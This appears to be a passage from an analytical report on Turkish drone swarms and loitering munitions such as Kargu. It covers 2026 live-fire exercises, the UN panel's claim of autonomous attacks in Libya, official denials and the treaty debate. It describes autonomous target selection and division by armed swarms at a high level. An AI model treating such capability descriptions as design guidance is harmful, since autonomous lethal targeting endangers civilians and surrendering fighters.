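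### Ground vehicles and HAVELSAN's tests

HAVELSAN's BARKAN is the uncrewed ground vehicle with the clearest path from trial to purchase. The company ran the first one at the end of 2020 and delivered the vehicle to the Turkish military in 2022, and SSB signed for BARKAN 3 in 2026. HAVELSAN unveiled a larger model, the 1,400 kg Kapgan, which can launch a drone to extend its range. *Havelsan's new UGV has swarming capability in mind* (Gosselin-Malo, 2022) reported that Kapgan was due to enter service before 2024. HAVELSAN intended Kapgan to be compatible with swarm software, but compatibility alone does not mean it can work in a swarm.

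HAVELSAN tested its Digital Troop concept in Ankara in August 2023. The project combines training simulation, wearable equipment and robots under a shared command system. *Turkey's Havelsan tests robots, drone swarm for Digital Troop concept* (Ozberk, 2023) describes a field test in which one operations centre controlled two Baha drones, two BARKAN vehicles and a swarm of five smaller drones. Mehmet Akif Nacar, who led HAVELSAN, said that two drones watched from above and guided the ground vehicles to targets while the swarm scouted.

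Nacar's account does not distinguish what the vehicles did automatically from what the staff in the centre did. If five people each controlled part of the operation, it was mainly a test of communication and shared displays, whereas control by one person would have come much closer to the purpose of a swarm. HAVELSAN told Ozberk that it had been developing the project for three years, but his report does not link SSB to the test.

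The division of work is clearer in HAVELSAN's October 2026 demonstration, which Anadolu Ajansı covered in *İnsansız hava ve deniz araçları "ortak akılda" buluştu*. The USV-12, an uncrewed vessel made by VN Deniz Teknolojileri, sailed autonomously, carrying a SAGAN drone made by ASİSGUARD. The drone took off by itself and dropped a 60 mm mortar round on a chosen target. HAVELSAN supplied the command software, and an operator controlled the attack.

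The demonstration involved only two vehicles, so it is weak evidence about swarms. It is more useful as evidence of integration, because one company's software ran a vessel and a drone made by two others. SSB was asking for the same ability on a larger scale in ALFA's common control scenario, although Anadolu Ajansı does not connect the demonstration with ALFA or SSB.

### Kargu and the live-fire exercises of 2026

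Kargu is STM's rotary-wing loitering munition, light enough for a soldier to carry. The operator launches it, looks for a target through its camera and sends it into the target to explode on impact. The ordinary version needs an operator for each drone in the air, which limits how many a unit can use at once.

The swarm version adds software that lets one operator direct many drones. STM's *Swarm Intelligence UAV Project* describes drones that avoid each other, scan an area, split up by mission or payload, and recognise and track objects with computer vision. The operator can add or remove drones during the flight. A swarm could therefore keep searching after losing several drones, which matters because these drones destroy themselves in use.

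STM showed 20 Kargu drones at Ateş Serbest-2026, a live-fire exercise at Polatlı near Ankara in October. According to Savunma Günlüğü's *Kargular Sürü Halinde Saldırdı, Hedefleri İmha Etti!* (2026), after "enemy" infantry was detected, the drones took off autonomously under one operator and flew to the area. They communicated directly with each other, detected and classified targets, and divided them among themselves. They then split into two groups of ten, attacked at the same time with live anti-personnel warheads, and hit every target. The defence minister and the Chief of the General Staff watched the attack.

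The Savunma Günlüğü article reads like a company press release and mentions no jamming, decoys or nearby civilians. The organisers also chose the ground and the targets, so a perfect score in front of the minister is weak evidence of how the swarm would perform in a war. Still, launching 20 armed drones, keeping them apart and having them strike in two coordinated groups is a serious technical result, far beyond the five drones on a set route that SSB asked for in 2019. It was the second such attack of the year, after one with 20 Kargus at the multinational EFES-2026 exercise in May.

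The operator's role is much less clear. Savunma Günlüğü calls the attack autonomous but also says one operator controlled it. The operator might have approved each target, approved the attack once for all 20 drones, or only launched them and kept the ability to recall them. The first arrangement would keep a human in the loop. In the third, the swarm would be an autonomous weapon if the software made the final choice of targets. Approving 20 targets one by one before a simultaneous strike is possible, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that makes a swarm attractive.

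SSB had a limited role in both exercises. *Aselsan highlights field-proven air defence, electronic warfare and command systems* (Chomsky, 2026) reports that the armed forces coordinated EFES-2026, while SSB coordinated the industry display beside it. *ASELSAN teknolojileri Ateş Serbest-2026'da göz doldurdu* (Kartal, 2026) describes SSB in the same role at Ateş Serbest. Neither this role nor SSB's stake in STM shows that SSB has ordered the swarm version for the Turkish forces.

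Baykar, the private company best known for the Bayraktar TB2 drone, showed a rival swarm at the same exercise, made up of catapult-launched loitering munitions called Sivrisinek. Savunma Günlüğü's *Otonom Sürü Zekasıyla Kusursuz İmha* (2026) reports that 20 of them flew "completely autonomously" before ten broke off and struck their targets. As with Kargu, the human role is uncertain. Baykar may be further ahead commercially, since Sivrisinek has already entered the Azerbaijani army's inventory. Baykar is also working with the Italian firm Leonardo on K-SWARM, which is meant to improve coordination between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. *Leonardo and Baykar complete first K-SWARM live flight tests in Türkiye* (Singsit, 2026) reported the end of the first flight tests in June. Neither appears to be an SSB project. SSB's only visible connection is the exhibition it coordinated at Ateş Serbest,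 which is not evidence that it funded or directed Baykar's work.

There is even less evidence that Turkey has used swarms in combat. haber.aero counts Turkey among the few countries with swarm technology and reports that it has used the technology in recent operations. The statement is too general to show whether the drones divided targets among themselves or several crews only attacked at the same time. Kargu's reported use in Libya is a separate matter because the dispute there is about human control of the weapon, not whether it flew in a swarm.

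## What officials say about autonomous weapons and human control

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo for the Security Council, named the Kargu drone as an example of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" used in the Libyan war. The panel claimed less than many news reports suggested. İsmail Demir, then head of SSB, and the head of STM, which makes the drone, both denied that it attacked autonomously, though their denials differ slightly.

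### What the UN panel wrote about Kargu

In early 2020 Khalifa Haftar's forces were besieging Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Turkey backed the government with frigates, air defence guns, howitzers and drones. The government went on the offensive in late March. According to the panel, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The panel said these systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ...".

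The "or" in this wording means that ordinary drones with human crews could have made any given attack. The sentence about programming describes how the munitions were set up, and the panel gives no date, place or victim for an attack made without an operator. Connecticut Public (2021) noted that the panel did not explicitly say autonomous weapons had killed anyone.

Some accounts overstated the passage. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* quoted the key sentence but replaced the mention of ordinary drones with an ellipsis, so the quotation attributed the hunting only to autonomous weapons. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for law students, reprints a Verge article in which James Vincent wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result. In the panel's text, that phrase refers to losses among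 Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems.

The sourcing is also hard to trace. Aviation Week's *UN* reported that the claim rested on a single confidential source, but the footnote citing that source follows a later sentence about electronic jamming. The Kargu sentences have no source note except a pointer to an illustrated annex. A general note to that part of the report lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, published studies, the panel's own analysis and social media. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* adds that the panel gathered its evidence mostly from a distance, because of the war and the pandemic. According to the French site, the panel could hardly have known that the drones were flying fully autonomously without equipment to intercept their radio signals. It would have needed to show that no operator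 was in contact with the drone, which witnesses on the ground could not have seen.

Kargu's presence in Libya is much better established. The panel listed its transfer, identified on 27 May 2020, as a Turkish violation of the embargo. Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that the forces in Libya had used it several times (*Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'*, 2021).

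The panel also found a financial link between Libya and a company that SSB owns, though this has no visible connection to Kargu. In letters from 2019, the Libyan interior ministry asked to transfer €70.4 million to SSTEK, the technology company Savunma Sanayi Teknolojileri. The panel thought it almost certain that the payments were for military equipment supplied in breach of the embargo. It sent a letter about the payments in December 2019 and received no response.

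### How SSB and STM answered

In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Demir said the Turkish Armed Forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order, which left "no possibility" of the kind of attack described. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack until the drone strikes, according to the EurAsian Times (2021). The military sources who spoke to Al-Monitor also said operators decided on the strikes.

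| Speaker | Flight to the target | Decision to attack | Could Kargu attack by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demir, SSB | Under human control | A final order, and only against a target identified with 100% certainty | Yes, technically |
| Güleryüz, STM | Autonomous navigation | An operator presses a button and can cancel | "We are not there yet" |
| Turkish military sources | Autonomous as far as the target area | Operators on the ground | It has an autonomous mode, but the drones were not allowed to select and hit targets with AI |

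In all three accounts, a person is in charge of the attack. The accounts may differ on flight only in wording, since Demir could have meant that a person chooses the destination. The difference in the last column matters more, because Güleryüz seems to have been denying that the technology was ready, while Demir accepted that Turkey could field it but denied that Turkish forces would use it that way. If Demir was right, only a military procedure kept Kargu from being an autonomous weapon, and commanders could change that procedure without modifying the drone.

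Demir's assurance also covered only the Turkish Armed Forces. The panel was describing a campaign by forces loyal to the Libyan government, with Turkish advisers and equipment. If Libyan crews operated some of the drones, they may not have been under Turkish command. The assurance would not cover exports either, which Güleryüz hoped to expand, particularly in Asia. A foreign buyer follows its own rules unless the software or the sales contract prevents it.

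The 100% standard is also hard to take literally, because soldiers looking at a camera image make mistakes too. Demir cited no regulation, contract term or test in the remarks that TurDef quotes. SSB writes the contracts and inspects the goods, so it could give people a way to check his assurance. For example, it could require that the warhead stay unarmed until an operator confirms the target, and test this with the radio link cut. However, SSB has a conflict of interest, because it is both a part-owner of STM and its customer.

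A demonstration can at least partly confirm Demir's promises about capability, such as the one he made for the ROBOTİM robots, but it cannot confirm that an operator will approve every attack in a war, because that depends on what crews do under pressure and when the communications link fails. Demir's spoken assurance also does not bind Haluk Görgün, who succeeded him as head of SSB.

STM's marketing has also changed. In a 2025 STM announcement about tests against small attack drones, Güleryüz described a Kargu with a radio-frequency seeker as fully autonomous. STM's brochure *Rotary Wing Loitering Munition System* is more careful, saying that this Kargu detects radio emitters autonomously but keeps a "man-in-the-loop" for the strike. So "fully autonomous" need not mean that the drone chooses whom to attack. The brochure lists the controllers of first-person-view drones among its targets.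 A person normally holds the controller, so striking it would mean striking that person, and a radio signal alone may not show whether they are a soldier.

### What researchers made of the two accounts

Researchers have mostly not sided with either the panel or the Turkish denials. Zachary Kallenborn, who wrote one of the first articles about the passage, thought it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, was more sceptical. According to Vincent's article, he accepted that Kargu could operate autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was" used that way. He also noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, so it is hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

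*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, says that classifying Kargu would require knowing what it can do. If it could carry out every step of an attack and distinguish many kinds of target, it would meet most definitions of an autonomous weapon. If it only locked on to a moving object and followed it, it would be closer to a heat-seeking missile. UNIDIR suspected that Kargu was somewhere in between. UNIDIR also counted programming the mission as a form of human control, which would make the distinction less clear.

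Both accounts could be partly true. An operator might press a button while the link was working, and the drone might then finish the attack without it. STM could fairly say that a person had authorised the strike, and the panel could fairly say that the munition needed no connection. It would still matter whether the operator had chosen a particular vehicle or only an area for the drone to search. The panel's phrase for the capability, "fire, forget and find", suggests an area. Once the link was gone, the operator would also lose the option to cancel that Güleryüz described.

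Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the debate over the first autonomous killing misses the legal issues. The law already requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to spare anyone who is wounded or surrendering. A commander could largely meet the first requirement by using the drone only where no civilians are expected. Sparing the wounded and surrendering is harder, particularly when the targets are retreating troops. A camera may not detect that a man is unconscious, and a drone that identifies fighters by their weapons could attack someone too badly hurt to drop his rifle. Nasu warns that using a system known to be unable to spare these people may amount to an order to give no quarter, which is illegal.

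This seems a better test of Turkish policy than the argument about Libya, because it applies even if an operator approved every strike. A person who approves 20 targets in a few seconds may be no better than the software at noticing a surrender. But Nasu's approach works only if someone can establish afterwards what happened, and both Kallenborn and UNIDIR stress that an autonomous Kargu looks just like one under manual control. Even taking the weapon apart might not show what it can do. A record of each operator's commands would help if investigators could obtain it. The panel had little success with such requests, and found that Turkey did not answer its enquiries about arms trafficking in any detail.

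### Turkey's votes at the United Nations

The Foreign Ministry, not SSB, represents Turkey at the UN. The foreign minister has no seat on the committee that decides what SSB buys, so the ministry's votes are not statements of procurement policy.

The UN General Assembly's most recent resolution on autonomous weapons, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), follows others from 2023 and 2024. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to these weapons but did not ban any of them. It called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss the subject in Geneva, to finish the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations".

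The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records a vote of 164 in favour and 6 against, with 7 abstentions, on 1 December 2025. Turkey abstained, along with Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland and Saudi Arabia. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea voted against. Turkey was also not listed as a sponsor of the text.

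On the same day, the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, for a broader resolution on military AI that set up informal exchanges between states in Geneva. Turkey was not among the ten states that opposed it or abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. Turkey may therefore be comfortable discussing military AI in general but reluctant to support a text that points towards negotiations on autonomous weapons.

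Turkey's reason for abstaining can't be inferred from the vote or from the other abstainers, since Poland and Iran, which also abstained, are unlikely to share the same concerns. With a growing drone industry, Turkey might want to avoid committing to limits, or it might object to a definition or to the choice of forum. But if Turkish operators do approve every attack, as Demir and Güleryüz maintained, a rule requiring this would change little for Turkey today. The abstention therefore fits better with caution about future weapons than with a need to protect the practice that officials describe.

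### The case for a treaty, and against one

The International Committee of the Red Cross set out the case for new law in August 2021, in a statement that Rešlová also reprints. Its central point is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack. Something in the surroundings triggers the weapon by matching a stored profile. The user therefore finds it difficult to predict the effects, and the law of war requires people to make judgements about those effects before they attack. The Red Cross proposed three rules:

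- States would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- They would ban autonomous weapons that target people.
- For all other autonomous weapons, they would limit the kinds of target, the area and the length of use, keep them away from civilians, and require a person who can step in and switch them off.

The second rule could affect Turkey most. It would forbid the Kargu swarm that STM showed at Polatlı if the software rather than the operator made the final choice of targets.

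Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) describes growing support for this combination of bans and limits. In September 2025, 42 states said in Geneva that they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft text. The campaign was disappointed that the resolution did not call for immediate talks. It urged states to commit to them at the convention's review conference, due after the group's mandate ended in 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also pressed for a binding agreement, and told world leaders in 2025 that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", as UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality* reports.

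In his article for the Lieber Institute, Nasu opposes a comprehensive ban. He argues that weapons treaties work only when states share a political interest and the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its military benefits, which is hard to judge while a technology is new. He also asks why a drone that selects its targets accurately should be less humane than artillery that hits a whole area. This comparison assumes the drone is accurate, but UNIDIR expected weapons like Kargu to fail constantly in complex surroundings. Nasu relies on commanders to keep such weapons away from civilians, while the Red Cross wants to make a similar limit legally binding. They disagree most about weapons that target people, which Nasu would allow under strict conditions and the Red Cross would not.

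### Parliament's AI commission

Parliament has examined AI through a research commission whose remit covers the benefits of AI, its legal basis and the prevention of its risks. The Grand National Assembly of Turkey's *TÜBİTAK Ankara Çalışma Ziyareti Tutanakları* (2025) records the commission's first outside visit, to the state research council TÜBİTAK on 3 February 2025. The chair, Fatih Dönmez, told his hosts that the commission would consider whether new laws were needed. He also mentioned the danger of malicious people using technology to steer individuals and society. Rules on who approves an attack would fit within the commission's remit.

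Mehmet Haklıdır, who directs TÜBİTAK's AI institute, gave the members the military example of software that F-16 pilots could fight against in training, first on the ground and later in the air. His list of priority uses for AI included health, education, driverless vehicles and cybersecurity, but not weapons. He described showing students a picture of a battered suspension bridge. Most say they would not cross it, although hardly any have been on a suspension bridge, and Haklıdır said that AI could not yet make that sort of judgement.

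He was not talking about targeting, but a soldier must make a similar judgement about whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or, in one of Nasu's examples, a farmer defending his land. AI models have improved a great deal since Haklıdır spoke, but a loitering munition carries a far smaller computer than those that run the best models.
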